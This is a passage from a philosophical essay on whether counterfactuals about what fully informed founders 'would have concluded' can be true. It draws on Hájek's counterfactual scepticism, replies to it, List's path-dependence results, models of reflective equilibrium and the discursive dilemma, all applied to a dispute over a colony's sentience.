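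Unlimited reflection can raise the chance of a discovery to 1 without guaranteeing it. Suppose that in every year of reflection the founders have the same small chance of discovering a decisive argument, whatever happened in earlier years. If they reflect for ever, the chance that they eventually discover it is 1, but they might never do so, just as a coin tossed for ever might land tails every time. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek uses this coin to argue that even a chance of 1 does not make a "would" claim true. But on the formula Hájek proposes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, a conditional chance of 1 is enough. The formula therefore makes it true that the founders would have discovered the argument, a claim that is false on the earlier reasoning.

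### Imprecision without chance

If the laws of nature are deterministic, there is no chance in the founders' debate, since the exact state of the founders and their surroundings fixes everything they will later think. Hájek argues that most counterfactuals would still be false, because their antecedents are too imprecise.

Hájek imagines a very thin glass that would break if struck anywhere except on one small tough spot on its base. "If someone had struck the glass, it would have broken" is then false, because they might have struck the spot. The laws settle what happens after any particular blow, but the antecedent does not specify which blow. Also, for every ordinary arrangement of the air molecules in his office, there is a very similar one from which the laws would take all the molecules into a corner without any chance event. He concludes that it is false that he would be breathing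 normally if he were in his office.

Hájek quotes Edgington making the same point about coins. Even if coin tossing is deterministic, we can't tell how a coin would have landed just by supposing that you had tossed it. We would also have to suppose exactly how you tossed it. Some philosophers think that imprecision about starting conditions is a source of genuine chance even if the world is deterministic, and Hájek is open to their view. If they are right, the argument from chance applies in a deterministic world too.

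According to Hájek's "poisoning principle", a counterfactual whose antecedent covers several cases is false if it is false for any one of them. Baghdad makes the claim that we would be in Italy false, however many Italian cities we add to the list. One case can make the counterfactual false even if the consequent only might fail there.

"The founders had full information and reflected without limit" covers a vast number of cases. They could watch the film of the colony recoiling from the wire before or after studying the diagram, meet in summer or winter, and sit beside friends or rivals. If the laws are deterministic, each fully described case has exactly one outcome, but R □→ S is true only if S is the outcome in all of them. The neighbours therefore gain little by arguing that human brains are deterministic.

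A follower of Lewis would answer that only the possible worlds closest to ours count. This works fairly well for the jumper and the office, since worlds where the air rushes into a corner seem remote from ours. It works less well for the founders. Worlds where they watch the film first are as close to ours as worlds where they study the diagram first, so if the order changes the verdict, Lewis's theory also makes both communities' claims false. One can therefore reject Hájek's scepticism about plates and jumps and still agree with him about the colony.

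This agreement depends on whether the order would change the verdict, and Hájek's argument doesn't establish that it would. We know from physics that a plate can fall in exceptional ways, but we would need facts about how people reason to know whether seeing a film before a diagram would sway fully informed founders.

### What people may still say

Hájek makes an exception for counterfactuals whose antecedents guarantee their consequents, whether by logic, by the meanings of words or by the laws of nature. For example, it is true that if he were in Australia, he would be in Australia or Morocco. Under determinism, an antecedent that described a jump molecule by molecule could also guarantee a landing, but nobody describes jumps in that much detail. The founders' clause would fall under the exception if "full information" included the answer to the communities' dispute. A drafter could also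 deliberately choose an antecedent that guarantees the outcome.

He also accepts many counterfactuals that mention probability. As Li observes, there is nothing wrong with saying that if someone had struck a match, it would probably have lit, but it might not have. According to Hájek, truths like this explain how people manage so well with counterfactuals that are strictly false. When someone says that a jumper would have come down, it is true that she would very probably have come down. Hájek calls treating this very high chance as a certainty a rounding error, which is usually as harmless as saying that it is two o'clock when your watch reads 1:58. The original claim is false but assertable, meaning that it is proper to say. How high the chance must be for this may vary with the occasion.

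Assertability also removes the contradiction about the 2,302 questions. If the standard for assertion is a chance of 0.9, the arbiter may say of each panel that it would have reached the expected verdict, but not that all of them would have, because the chance of that is only about 0.1.

Hájek warns philosophers who explain causation or knowledge in terms of counterfactuals that their theories work only if those counterfactuals are true, not just approximately true. The same applies to Railton's account of a person's good. If there is any chance that the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink milk instead of clear liquids, it is false that the informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's account clear liquids are not good for him. Railton could say instead that something is good for Lonnie if his informed self would very probably want him to want it.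 This is a natural repair, but it makes Lonnie's good depend on how high a probability counts as "very probably".

Even a claim about probability can be false if its antecedent is too imprecise. A coin tossed feebly an inch above the ground may not have an even chance of landing heads, so "if someone had tossed the coin, it would have had an even chance of landing heads" may be false. A vaguer claim, such as that the chance of S would have been at least 0.9, is more likely to be true, because it can hold even if the chance varies a little with how the founders are informed.

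Hájek also suggests that free acts may have no chances at all. How often something happens is usually good evidence of its chance, but a person can raise her foot as often or as rarely as she likes. If the founders' votes would have been free in this way, it may be false that S would have had a chance of at least 0.9, and an arbiter could not defend R □→ S as a rounding error.

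## Do the replies to Hájek rescue claims about reflection?

Most philosophers reject counterfactual scepticism because they are sure that a dropped plate would have fallen. Many of their replies to Hájek treat the exceptions, such as a plate that flies off sideways, as too remote to matter. A reply of this kind helps a reflection clause only when the exceptions to that clause are remote too. In the earlier example, a traveller might have described the dog and the colony to the founders. Suppose their verdict on the dog was all but certain, while the chance of S was about one half because it depended on who drew the first speech. Such a reply will rescue the claim about the dog, but neither community's claim about the colony.

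### Remarkable events and atypical ones

Hájek's lottery argument rules out the simplest reply, which is to ignore every improbable outcome. As Stefánsson notes in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (2017), ignoring them all would imply that a dropped plate would not have landed on any point of the floor.

David Lewis proposed in 1986 that an improbable event makes a world more remote only if the event is also remarkable. He called such an event a quasi-miracle. It breaks no law of nature, but its chance outcomes seem coordinated. A monkey typing a long treatise on anti-realism would be a quasi-miracle. A monkey typing equally long gibberish would not, although any particular string of gibberish is just as improbable. A plate whose particles all happen to carry it sideways is like the treatise, while a plate that lands an inch to the left is like the gibberish. Worlds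 with the sideways plate are therefore further from ours, so it is true that the plate would have fallen.

People differ in what they find remarkable, and it would be odd if the truth of claims about plates depended on this. In 2008 J. Robert G. Williams suggested using typicality instead, an idea from the mathematics of randomness. Roughly, an outcome is atypical if it has a pattern that a chance process would almost never produce, such as a million heads in a row.

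Neither proposal answers Hájek's argument from imprecise antecedents, because a blow that happens to land on a glass's one tough spot isn't remarkable or atypical. Stefánsson makes the same point about someone who drops a plate with one hand and catches it with the other.

Both proposals rescue the claim about the dog, since it would have taken similar freak events in many brains at once for the founders to deny that the dog could feel. They don't help with the colony, because nothing remarkable happens when one delegate rather than another draws the first speech, or when a useful comparison fails to occur to anyone. Lewis's proposal could even distort the result. If a stroke of genius counted as a quasi-miracle, nobody would have one in the closest worlds, and the founders would miss any argument that took unusual luck to find.

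### Which possibilities count?

Karen Lewis argued in 2016 that a counterfactual is about the closest worlds that are relevant in the conversation. In a kitchen, the possibility that the plate would fly sideways is irrelevant, so "it would have fallen" is true. Once a physicist mentions quantum mechanics, the same words can express something false. This explains why people say that a plate would have fallen, then back down when someone points out that it might not have.

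Sandgren and Steele's *Levelling counterfactual scepticism* (2020) illustrates how hard it is to dismiss a possibility once someone has raised it. We can say that if Alice came to the party it would be fun, and then add that if she came and the house caught fire it would not be. If we say these in the opposite order, the remark about fun is harder to accept, because we are already considering a fire.

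In the colony's case, the possibility that threatens each community's claim is the one the other community is arguing for. When they talk among themselves, the neighbours can ignore the worlds that end in not-S and the keepers can ignore the worlds that end in S, but an arbiter who hears both sides has to consider both. The claim about the dog is safer, although a keeper who wanted to mistreat dogs might try to make it false by raising quantum-mechanical possibilities with the arbiter. Karen Lewis could reply that speakers can be mistaken about what is relevant, so mentioning a possibility need not make it relevant.

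Boylan says this kind of theory must also let the standards for *knowledge* vary with the conversation. Otherwise, in the strict conversations where "would" claims are false, we would also know almost nothing about the future.

Sandgren and Steele worry that, on Karen Lewis's theory, facts about what depends on what still vary with human conversation. They propose that each counterfactual belongs to a domain of inquiry, a field concerned with some regularity in the world, such as fundamental physics or how promptly a certain café serves its customers. "If you had dropped the glass, it would have shattered" then means that it would have shattered in circumstances fitting for the relevant domain, here the behaviour of ordinary objects. Strange arrangements of particles count as interference in that domain, so the claim is true. In a lecture on statistical mechanics, where nothing physically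 possible counts as interference, the claim is false.

Sandgren and Steele take the idea from laws that hold "other things being equal". Shield volcanoes erupt in quiet flows of lava, except for an unusual type that explodes. Mount Pinatubo, which is not a shield volcano, exploded in 1991. They think it is natural to count "If Pinatubo had been a shield volcano, it would have erupted quietly" as true, because the unusual type falls outside the ordinary science of volcanoes. But they think it would be false before a committee deciding how much an official was to blame for the damage, if people had been unsure what type of volcano Pinatubo was. An arbiter's position is more like the committee's.

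Hájek holds that science supports scepticism by showing that the world is chancy. Sandgren and Steele reply that even if physics is chancy, not every regularity in every science has to be. Peter Lipton raised a different difficulty in 1999, which is that even if a law holds other things being equal, we may have no reason to think they would have been equal in a particular case. Sandgren and Steele answer that if we read a law with an unspoken restriction, we should read the counterfactuals it supports with the same restriction. This seems reasonable when explaining how volcanoes work, but less so when a ruling depends on what would have happened to one volcano.

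This reply requires exceptions to come from outside the regularity, but they need not be improbable. Burst pipes spoil parties fairly often, yet they can still count as interference in a claim about Alice's company. Sandgren and Steele accept that a fair coin might land tails even when nothing interferes, so it remains false that it would have landed heads. A fire in the meeting hall would interfere with the founders' debate, but their draw for the first speech is like the coin, because somebody has to speak first in any debate.

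It is also unclear which domain the clause belongs to. The neighbours could appeal to the psychology of sympathy and treat whatever dulls the founders' pity as interference, while the keepers could appeal to the psychology of evidence and treat the pity itself as interference. Sandgren and Steele recommend being permissive when the domain is unclear, so that a counterfactual does not clearly support scepticism if it is true on some respectable reading. That is harmless when friends are talking about Alice, but here each community's claim might be true on some respectable reading.

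### When "might" is about what someone knows

Hájek also argues that "they might not have" refutes "they would have". Stalnaker and Keith DeRose hold that a speaker who says the founders might not have concluded S means only that, for all she knows, they would not have. If so, "They would have concluded S, but they might not have" is consistent. It sounds wrong because the speaker presents herself as knowing something and then admits she doesn't.

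The explanation depends on the idea that people should assert only what they know. Hájek doubts this, because someone can say that the pub closes at a certain time and then add, "Trust me: I know that it does." He thinks the addition would be redundant if asserting something already presented the speaker as knowing it. Stefánsson replies that the speaker is reassuring her listener that she has followed the rule. If she had added "at least, I believe it does", she would have been taking something back, which suggests that she had first claimed more than belief.

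Stefánsson still thinks the theory is inadequate. The plate's flying off sideways is a physical possibility, not just something the speaker cannot rule out. Reinterpreting "might" also doesn't change what happens in the closest worlds. If the plate flies off sideways in some of them, then on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's it is still not true that the plate would have fallen.

On this reply, "the founders might have decided otherwise" means only that nobody knows what they would have decided, so the keepers can't refute R □→ S merely by saying it. But the neighbours still have to show that R □→ S is true, and reinterpreting "might" doesn't break a tie.

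### High chance as the condition for truth

Hannes Leitgeb's theory makes remoteness part of the truth condition. In the simplified form that Sandgren and Steele discuss,

A □→ C is true if and only if ch(C | A) is sufficiently high.

The arbiter with 2,302 questions found that a rule like this conflicts with Agglomeration. A defender could give up Agglomeration, or say that it holds within a single context and that considering all the questions together changes the context.

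Another odd result of the simplified theory is that a counterfactual and its antecedent can both be true while its consequent is false. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the chance that the founders would judge the colony sentient if the traveller came was 0.97. The traveller did come, but the founders concluded that the colony felt nothing. On this theory, it is still true that if he came they would judge it sentient. That truth and the fact that he came seem to guarantee that they judged it sentient, but we cannot infer that they did. Sandgren and Steele note that defenders can complicate the theory to avoid such results or explain why the inference fails.

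The theory makes the claim about the dog true and both claims about the colony false, if the chance of S was one half. But it doesn't make both sides' claims false whenever people disagree. The two communities' disagreement doesn't show that the founders would have been evenly divided. If the chance of S was 0.97, the neighbours' claim is true, however strongly the keepers object. Still, the disagreement is some evidence against such a high chance, since both communities have the facts and draw opposite conclusions.

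### Unsettled claims that may still be true

Another reply accepts that the founders' verdict was a matter of chance, but denies that this makes either community's claim false. In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Kocurek examines two principles that together seem to support scepticism. One is that "C would have happened" and "C could have failed to happen" cannot both be true. The other is that if C would have had some chance of happening, it could have happened. Kocurek shows that these principles cause problems by asking whether "The coin will land heads, and there is a chance that it won't" is a contradiction.

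Suppose it is not a contradiction. Then we can ask what would be the case if it were true. The coin would land heads, because that is part of the supposition. It would also have a chance of not landing heads, so it could fail to. But by the first principle, these cannot both be true.

Suppose instead that it is a contradiction to say that the coin will land heads but has a chance of landing tails. If someone had tossed a fair coin, it would have had a chance of landing heads, so it could have landed heads. Since landing heads now implies having no chance of landing tails, the coin could have had no chance of landing tails. But it would have had a chance of landing tails, and these two claims again clash. It seems that no coin would have had a chance of each outcome. Hájek cannot accept this, because he relies on the truth of counterfactuals about probability.

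Kocurek responds by distinguishing truth from settled truth, which is truth with a chance of 1. The sentence about the coin can be true, since the coin may land heads, but it cannot be settled while there is still a chance of tails. Likewise, "the founders would have concluded S" and "there would have been a chance that they did not" cannot both be settled. Hájek infers that when the second is true the first is false. Kocurek thinks we may infer only that the first is unsettled, just as we don't conclude that a coin will not land heads merely because it might land tails.

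An unsettled claim can be true, unlike an indeterminate one. On Kocurek's theory, as on Stalnaker's, each world has a single closest world where the antecedent holds. The chance of a counterfactual is then the total chance of the worlds whose closest antecedent-world makes the consequent true. Suppose nobody tosses either of two fair coins. The claim that the first would have landed heads if tossed, and that the second would have landed heads if tossed, has a chance of one quarter, as most people would expect. The best theory Kocurek can construct for a sceptic treats "it would have landed heads" as equivalent to "it would have had a 100 per cent chance of landing heads". On that theory the combined claim has a chance of zero, because neither coin would have had a 100 per cent chance of landing heads.

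On this view, the claims about the dog and the colony are both unsettled, but the chance that the founders would have judged the dog sentient is very close to 1, while the chance for the colony is one half. An arbiter can therefore draw the distinction she needs without calling both claims false. However, she has only odds for the colony, and they do not determine how she should rule.

Hájek thinks that anyone who expects a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed has misunderstood chance. Kocurek replies that the same reasoning would rule out a fact about how a coin *will* land. Hájek points out in *Contra counterfactism* that claims about the future "all face their moment of reckoning", whereas claims about what would have happened do not. Kocurek grants that this difference is real but doubts that it makes chancy counterfactuals false. The difference still matters a good deal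 to the communities, because they could have waited for a verdict if the clause had referred their dispute to an assembly due to meet in the spring.

### Is it only scepticism about the future?

Boylan also relies on the comparison with the future, and argues that a counterfactual sceptic has to deny that we know very ordinary things. Suppose a woman is about to leave her office at five o'clock. She will take one of two routes home, each of which takes thirty minutes, and she knows that she will be home at half past five. Boylan's argument can be set out in four steps:

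1. She knows that either she will not take the first route or she will be home at half past five.
2. For all she knows, she will take the first route. She therefore knows that *if* she takes it, she will be home at half past five. In the same way, someone who knows that a card is either a club or a heart can conclude that if it isn't a club, it's a heart.
3. If she takes the first route, there is a small chance of a delay. If chance undermines "will" in conditionals as Hájek thinks it undermines "would", the conditional in step 2 is false.
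4. Nobody can know a falsehood, so she did not know that she would be home at half past five.

Hájek could accept his principle about "would" and reject the one about "will". Boylan replies that "If the plate is dropped it will smash, but there is a chance it won't" sounds as bad as the version with "would", so a sceptic who relies on one clash has no good reason to ignore the other. He also connects the two kinds of conditional by arguing that someone who knows at one o'clock that the plate will smash if anyone drops it at two seems to know at three, if nobody dropped it, that it would have smashed.

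This connection has exceptions, like Rieger's case of Holmes and the cook, where the conditional reflects only the speaker's evidence. Boylan therefore restricts the principle to knowledge based on how one thing depends on another.

Boylan concludes that chance conflicts only with knowing a counterfactual by strict standards. In ordinary conversation we know that the plate will smash, because the danger of being wrong is so small. When someone mentions quantum mechanics, the standards rise and we no longer count as knowing. He recommends treating "would" the same way, as a claim about one world selected at random from those where the antecedent holds. We can know that a plate would have smashed because the selected world is very unlikely to be one where the plate does something strange.

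Suppose the founders are still alive and will discuss both creatures next week. Someone who knows them well knows that they will judge the dog sentient. She does not know how they will decide about the colony, because that depends on the draw. Lowering the standards for knowledge would not help her, because her doubt is the ordinary kind people have about a close vote, not a sceptic's. Boylan's argument gives good reason to keep the claim about the dog, but it gives neither community a way to know that its claim about the colony is true.

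Boylan, by contrast, requires exceptions to be remote only for anyone to know a counterfactual, not for it to be true. He accepts that a counterfactual can be true even if the chance was heavily against it.

### David at Keilah

Theologians were arguing about truths of this kind centuries before Stalnaker and Lewis. In 1588 the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina published a book that tried to reconcile God's government of the world with human freedom. He held that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every situation. He thought God has this "middle knowledge" before deciding what to create, and so can plan all of history without forcing anyone's choices.

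Molina's followers found support in the first book of Samuel. David has rescued the town of Keilah, and King Saul wants to capture him. David asks God whether Saul will come to Keilah and whether the townspeople will hand David over. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so Saul calls off his expedition and the townspeople never have to choose. If God's answers were true, they seem to have been about what Saul and the townspeople *would* have done if David had stayed.

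Robert Adams objected in 1977 that nothing could make such claims true. The siege and surrender never happened. Logic does not require the people of Keilah to surrender David, and if they were free, no cause would have compelled them to. Their fear of Saul made it likely that they would give David up, but free people sometimes act out of character. Adams thought their characters and intentions could support at most the claim that they would *probably* have surrendered him. Philosophers call this the grounding objection. Alvin Plantinga, who defended a view like Molina's, replied that he was more confident that some such claims could be true than that every truth needs something to make it true.

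David needed only a probability, because a likely siege was reason enough to leave town. If the founders' characters made S very probable, the neighbours could make a similar case to an arbiter who accepted probability as enough. But when the founders' characters leave the verdict to a draw, only something like Molina's view would make one of the communities right.

### Primitive counterfacts

Stefánsson defends such a view without mentioning God. He accepts the primitive counterfacts that Todd and colleagues objected to. He argues that every answer to Hájek has some strange consequence, and that it is reasonable to accept these basic facts about what would have happened in order to keep the counterfactuals we ordinarily believe. He compares Tweedledee and Tweedledum's quarrel over the untossed coin to a quarrel over whether they are brains in vats, which no observation could settle either,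 even though one of them would be right.

His formal theory evaluates counterfactuals at pairs of worlds. The first world represents how things actually are, and the second represents how they would have been on a given supposition. Let w be the actual world, where nobody ever described the colony to the founders. Let u and v be worlds where the traveller describes it, and suppose the founders conclude S in u and not-S in v. The pairs ⟨w, u⟩ and ⟨w, v⟩ agree about everything that actually happened, but the neighbours' claim about the traveller's visit is true on the first pair and false on the second.

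The theory also answers Hájek's argument from imprecision by holding that, even if nobody dropped the plate, there is a fact about exactly how someone would have dropped it. Stefánsson admits that many people will find this implausible. For the founders, the theory would mean there is a fact about who would have drawn the first speech and which comparison would have occurred to whom.

People can have evidence about counterfacts, according to Stefánsson, because their confidence in a counterfactual should match the chance they expect its consequent to have had. He uses a version of a rule from Brian Skyrms:

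Cr(A □→ C) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Cr(CH<sub>i</sub>) × Ch<sub>i</sub>(C | A).

Here Cr is a person's degree of confidence, and each CH<sub>i</sub> is a hypothesis on which the chances are those given by Ch<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a historian has 0.5 confidence in each of two hypotheses, one on which the founders had a 0.9 chance of reaching S and one on which they had a 0.3 chance. Her confidence that they would have reached S should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. She might learn from new letters which hypothesis is correct, but she could not learn anything from them about the counterfact beyond the chance.

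Stefánsson suggests that someone knows a counterfactual only if it is true and she is justified in being almost certain of it. We can meet that condition for plates because people have watched many of them fall, and we could probably meet it for the founders and the dog. We can't meet it for the colony if the chance was one half. Counterfacts therefore make a claim's truth independent of remoteness, but no one can know the claim unless its chance is high.

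According to Boylan, Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* also raises the worry that two worlds could agree on everything that actually happens and still differ about what would have happened. Stefánsson accepts this possibility and points out that some philosophers think quantum mechanics already requires basic facts about possibility. Boylan thinks supervaluation can reduce the worry, but it would make both communities' claims indeterminate again.

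### A fact that nobody could detect

Suppose there is a counterfact about the colony, and two arbiters hear the dispute. One believes in counterfacts and is half confident that the founders would have concluded S. The other believes only that the chance of S was one half. They have the same evidence, and no further evidence could justify one of them in ruling differently from the other.

A counterfact could still matter to the communities, because the keepers might be breaking the agreement without knowing it. But a cautious arbiter can order gentle treatment because the chance of S was high enough to worry about, whether or not she believes in counterfacts.

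The drafters also probably wouldn't have wanted such a fact to decide the matter. They presumably deferred to the founders because of what the founders cared about and how they reasoned, but if the outcome depends on a draw, those concerns and that reasoning are compatible with either verdict. Two groups of founders could have had the same thoughts and feelings throughout their lives but opposite counterfacts about the colony. Letting a counterfact decide would be much like holding a lottery whose result nobody could check.

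## Does the conclusion depend on how the parties reflect?

The colony examples assumed that the founders' verdict would depend on small things, such as which witness they heard first or who was drawn to speak first. But fully informed people with unlimited time might reach the same verdict however they reflected. Whether they would depends on how they get from information to a conclusion.

### Two principles that conflict

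List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes someone who considers propositions one at a time. Her initial disposition towards each is the answer she would give if she considered it alone. If the propositions she has already accepted imply the next one, she accepts it, and if they imply its negation, she accepts the negation. Otherwise she follows her initial disposition. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule. A government follows it if it promises low taxes and then has to reject spending that it would have approved before making the promise.

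The founders know that the colony learns to avoid injury and that it consists entirely of unfeeling parts. Suppose they also find two principles plausible:

- **Learning:** whatever learns to avoid injury is sentient.
- **Composition:** nothing made wholly of unfeeling parts is sentient.

Given the facts about the colony, Learning and Composition cannot both be true. If the founders consider Learning first, nothing they have accepted counts against it, so they accept it, conclude that the colony is sentient (S), and then have to reject Composition. If they consider Composition first, they accept it, reject Learning, and conclude not-S. They have the same facts and dispositions in both cases, and they make no logical errors.

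List calls a process strongly path-dependent if one order of considering propositions leads people to accept a proposition and another leads them to accept its negation. He proves that some pair of orders will have this result if and only if the initial dispositions are inconsistent. A weaker kind of path-dependence arises when people's dispositions are consistent but they have not drawn out all the consequences. For example, the founders might find Learning plausible, have no inclination towards Composition, and feel unsure about S when they consider it alone. They would then leave S undecided if they considered it before Learning, but accept it if they considered it afterwards.

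Unlimited reflection should remove the weaker kind, because the founders could go back at the end and accept whatever follows from their other views. Going back would not remove the stronger kind, because by then the founders' opinions would be consistent and would give them no reason to reconsider the principle they had rejected.

Even if ideally rational founders would have had consistent dispositions to begin with, imagining the founders as rational doesn't determine what those dispositions would be. List agrees that path-dependence in a single person involves some failure of perfect rationality. But the actual founders pitied whatever shrank from injury and also demanded an organ of feeling, and removing either attitude would make them consistent.

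The founders could also accept each new proposition and revise their earlier opinions to fit, instead of giving those opinions priority. They would then end up with whichever principle they considered last, so for a given order, changing the rule changes whether they accept S or not-S.

Gold and List's *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) applies this model to framing effects, in which people's choices change with how the same problem is described. On their account, different descriptions can lead a person to consider the background propositions in different orders. For example, a caption that described the colony as "flinching" might bring Learning to the founders' minds first, while "withdrawing" might leave them free to start with Composition.

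### When order makes no difference

The founders might avoid this problem if they had degrees of confidence instead of accepting or rejecting each principle outright. The standard rule for changing one's confidence is Bayesian conditionalization. When a person becomes certain of some evidence E, her new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal her old confidence in H given E:

P<sub>new</sub>(H) = P<sub>old</sub>(H | E).

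Suppose a founder starts with a confidence of 0.5 in S. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a creature like this would learn from injury if it were sentient, and a 0.2 chance if it were not. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it would consist wholly of unfeeling parts if it were sentient, and a 0.6 chance if it were not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she also thinks that neither fact makes the other more or less likely once she knows whether the creature is sentient.

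| What she learns first | Confidence in S after one fact | Confidence in S after both |
|---|---|---|
| The colony learns from injury | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The colony's parts feel nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first fact multiplies the odds in favour of S by four and the second halves them, so together they double the odds in either order. Order would not matter even without the simplifying assumption, because after she learns A and B, her confidence in S should equal her earlier confidence in S conditional on "A and B", which is the same as "B and A". Order would matter only if she stopped after one fact, when her confidence would be 0.80 or 0.33 depending on which fact she had learned.

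Conditionalization requires her to become certain of the evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that leaves some doubt. If an experience changes her confidence in E to q, her new confidence in H should be

P<sub>new</sub>(H) = q × P<sub>old</sub>(H | E) + (1 − q) × P<sub>old</sub>(H | not-E).

Let E be the claim that a burn to one part of the colony changes how all the others behave. The founder is 0.9 confident in S given E and 0.1 confident given not-E. She examines the colony twice through a poor lens. One look leaves her 0.8 confident in E, and the other leaves her 0.3 confident. Her final confidence in S is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if the 0.3 look comes last, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the 0.8 look comes last. The order of the looks therefore determines whether her final confidence in S is above or below 0.5.

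A defender of Jeffrey's rule can reply that the two orders do not contain the same evidence, because a look that brings her down to 0.3 from 0.8 must be more discouraging than one that brings her down to 0.3 from 0.5. We could instead describe each look by how much it changes the odds of E. From a starting confidence of 0.5, the encouraging look multiplies the odds by 4 and the discouraging one multiplies them by 3/7. Together they multiply the odds by 12/7, which makes her about 0.63 confident in E and 0.61 confident in S in either order. This seems to describe a careful observer better, so uncertain evidence by itself gives little reason to expect that order would sway careful founders.

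The Bayesian result is of limited help with the colony because it assumes that each founder already has a fixed opinion about how strongly learning and composition bear on sentience, which is what the neighbours and the keepers disagree about. If watching the film first changes how much a founder thinks composition matters, she is not simply conditionalizing on facts about the colony, and the proof does not apply to her. Founders who did have fixed opinions would reach the same verdict whatever order they saw the evidence in, but that verdict would depend on the opinions they started with.

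### Which belief should give way?

Many philosophers describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles fit her judgements about cases. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed the idea, but it leaves open what to do when a principle and a judgement conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four possibilities. If a founder who accepts Composition sees the colony recoil and finds it obvious that it is suffering, she could

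1. ignore the intuition and keep the principle;
2. set the case aside and come back to it later;
3. change the principle;
4. change how closely a case must fit the principle before the principle applies to it.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee starting from the same place and considering the same cases. When an intuition first conflicts with a principle, Tweedledee ignores the intuition and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have followed the method correctly, but their different choices may affect how they treat later cases, and their views may never converge again.

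Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people who use the method of reflective equilibrium might end up disagreeing because they started from different places. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that they might disagree even if they started from the same place. They tested this with a computer simulation in which each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, and each agent starts with a rule that it adjusts as new cases arrive. The agents work alone, and the model guarantees that each reaches an equilibrium. The agents still tended to diverge. Giving them the same intuitions, starting rules or strategy for handling conflicts limited the divergence, but they could diverge even with extensive support of this kind.

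Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model to favour success, so they infer that real people would find it no easier to converge. This inference is reasonable for people who reflect alone. But the model's agents never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that discussion probably helps real communities to agree. The result therefore counts most strongly against a clause that depends on what each founder would have concluded by herself.

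The agents also meet cases one at a time, whereas fully informed founders might have every case before them at once. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a model in which all the cases are available together. It starts from a person's initial commitments and selects the theory that best combines systematicity, which roughly means covering a lot with few principles, and fit with those commitments. It then selects the commitments that best combine fit with the theory and faithfulness to the initial commitments. The two steps alternate until nothing changes.

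This removes the order in which cases arrive as a factor, but the modeller still has to decide how much weight to give to fit, systematicity and faithfulness. Founders who cared a great deal about faithfulness might keep their pity for the colony and accept a complicated theory with exceptions, while founders who cared more about systematicity might keep Composition and give up the pity. Full information about the colony would not determine which weights they should use.

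### Three signatories and two votes

Even if order made no difference to any founder individually, the founders could have a problem as a group. Suppose only three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, signed the agreement. They agree about what observers have seen, but disagree about whether the colony learns as a whole or each part merely adjusts to its neighbours, and about whether the Learning principle is true. All three accept that the colony is sentient if and only if both the colony learns as a whole and the principle is true.

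| | The colony as a whole learns | Whatever learns to avoid injury is sentient | The colony is sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion that follows, they reach S, but if they vote directly on whether the colony is sentient, they reach not-S by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The idea grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts where a majority of judges accepts each part of a claim but a majority also rejects the claim itself.

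Each founder's opinions are consistent, so imagining the founders as better reasoners would not remove the dilemma unless it also changed their opinions. It is also unclear which vote expresses what they concluded as a group. If they vote on the premises, a majority accepts each reason for the verdict, but the group must call the colony sentient when two of the three think it is not. If they vote on the conclusion, the verdict matches what those two think, but the two reject the claim for incompatible reasons.

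With the same votes, the conclusion is path-dependent if the three decide the questions in sequence and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. If they begin with the premises, they accept both and are committed to S. If they begin with whether the colony is sentient, they accept not-S. They then accept that the colony as a whole learns, so they must reject the Learning principle, although two of the three believe it.

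List proves that this also happens with procedures other than majority voting. Suppose a sequential procedure can handle every combination of consistent opinions, ignores who holds which opinion, and always accepts either a proposition or its negation. Then, for some combinations of opinions, its results will depend on the order in which the group takes up the propositions. A group could avoid this by letting one member decide everything, but the founders presumably did not agree to be bound by what Anna alone would have concluded.

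Path-dependence also gives people a reason to manipulate the result. Whoever sets the agenda can decide whether the group concludes S or not-S without changing anybody's mind. If the signatories vote on premises, Ben can get the verdict he believes in by voting against a premise he accepts, that the colony as a whole learns. An arbiter trying to work out what the founders would have concluded therefore has to decide whether to imagine them voting sincerely, and whether to imagine a chair with a stake in the outcome.

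Instead of voting, the three could talk until they agreed. Ben might persuade Anna that the Learning principle is false, which would produce not-S. Or Anna might persuade Clara that the colony as a whole learns, which would produce S by either vote even if Ben still disagreed. Requiring agreement would make the result depend on who persuaded whom, which may in turn depend on who spoke first.

### Reflection that never settles

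All these procedures end, but the founders might never stop changing their minds. Suppose they give priority to the present and reconsider one principle each year. In odd years they take up Learning, find it convincing, and drop Composition. In even years they do the reverse. Their verdict then alternates forever between S in odd years and not-S in even years.

We can say exactly what the founders would have thought in any given year, but "what they would have concluded" has no answer unless the clause says when to stop. This indeterminacy is not due to chance, a tie between worlds or a missing fact about the founders. If the clause does set a stopping year, what happens to the colony depends on whether that year is odd or even.

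Conditional Excluded Middle doesn't help here. If "concluded" means settled on a verdict for good, then even in a single closest world the founders settle on neither S nor not-S. The keepers could then truthfully say that the founders would not have concluded that the colony was sentient, and the neighbours could truthfully say that the founders would not have concluded that it was insentient.

The drafters can't always fix this by choosing the verdict that the founders would hold most of the time, because there may be no such verdict. In the yearly cycle, each verdict would get half the time. Or each period could last twice as long as the one before, so that the founders accept S for one year, not-S for two years, S for four, and so on. At the end of each period of not-S, they have spent exactly a third of the time accepting S. By the end of each later period of S, that share has risen to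 roughly two thirds. The share never settles, so in the long run they hold neither verdict most of the time.

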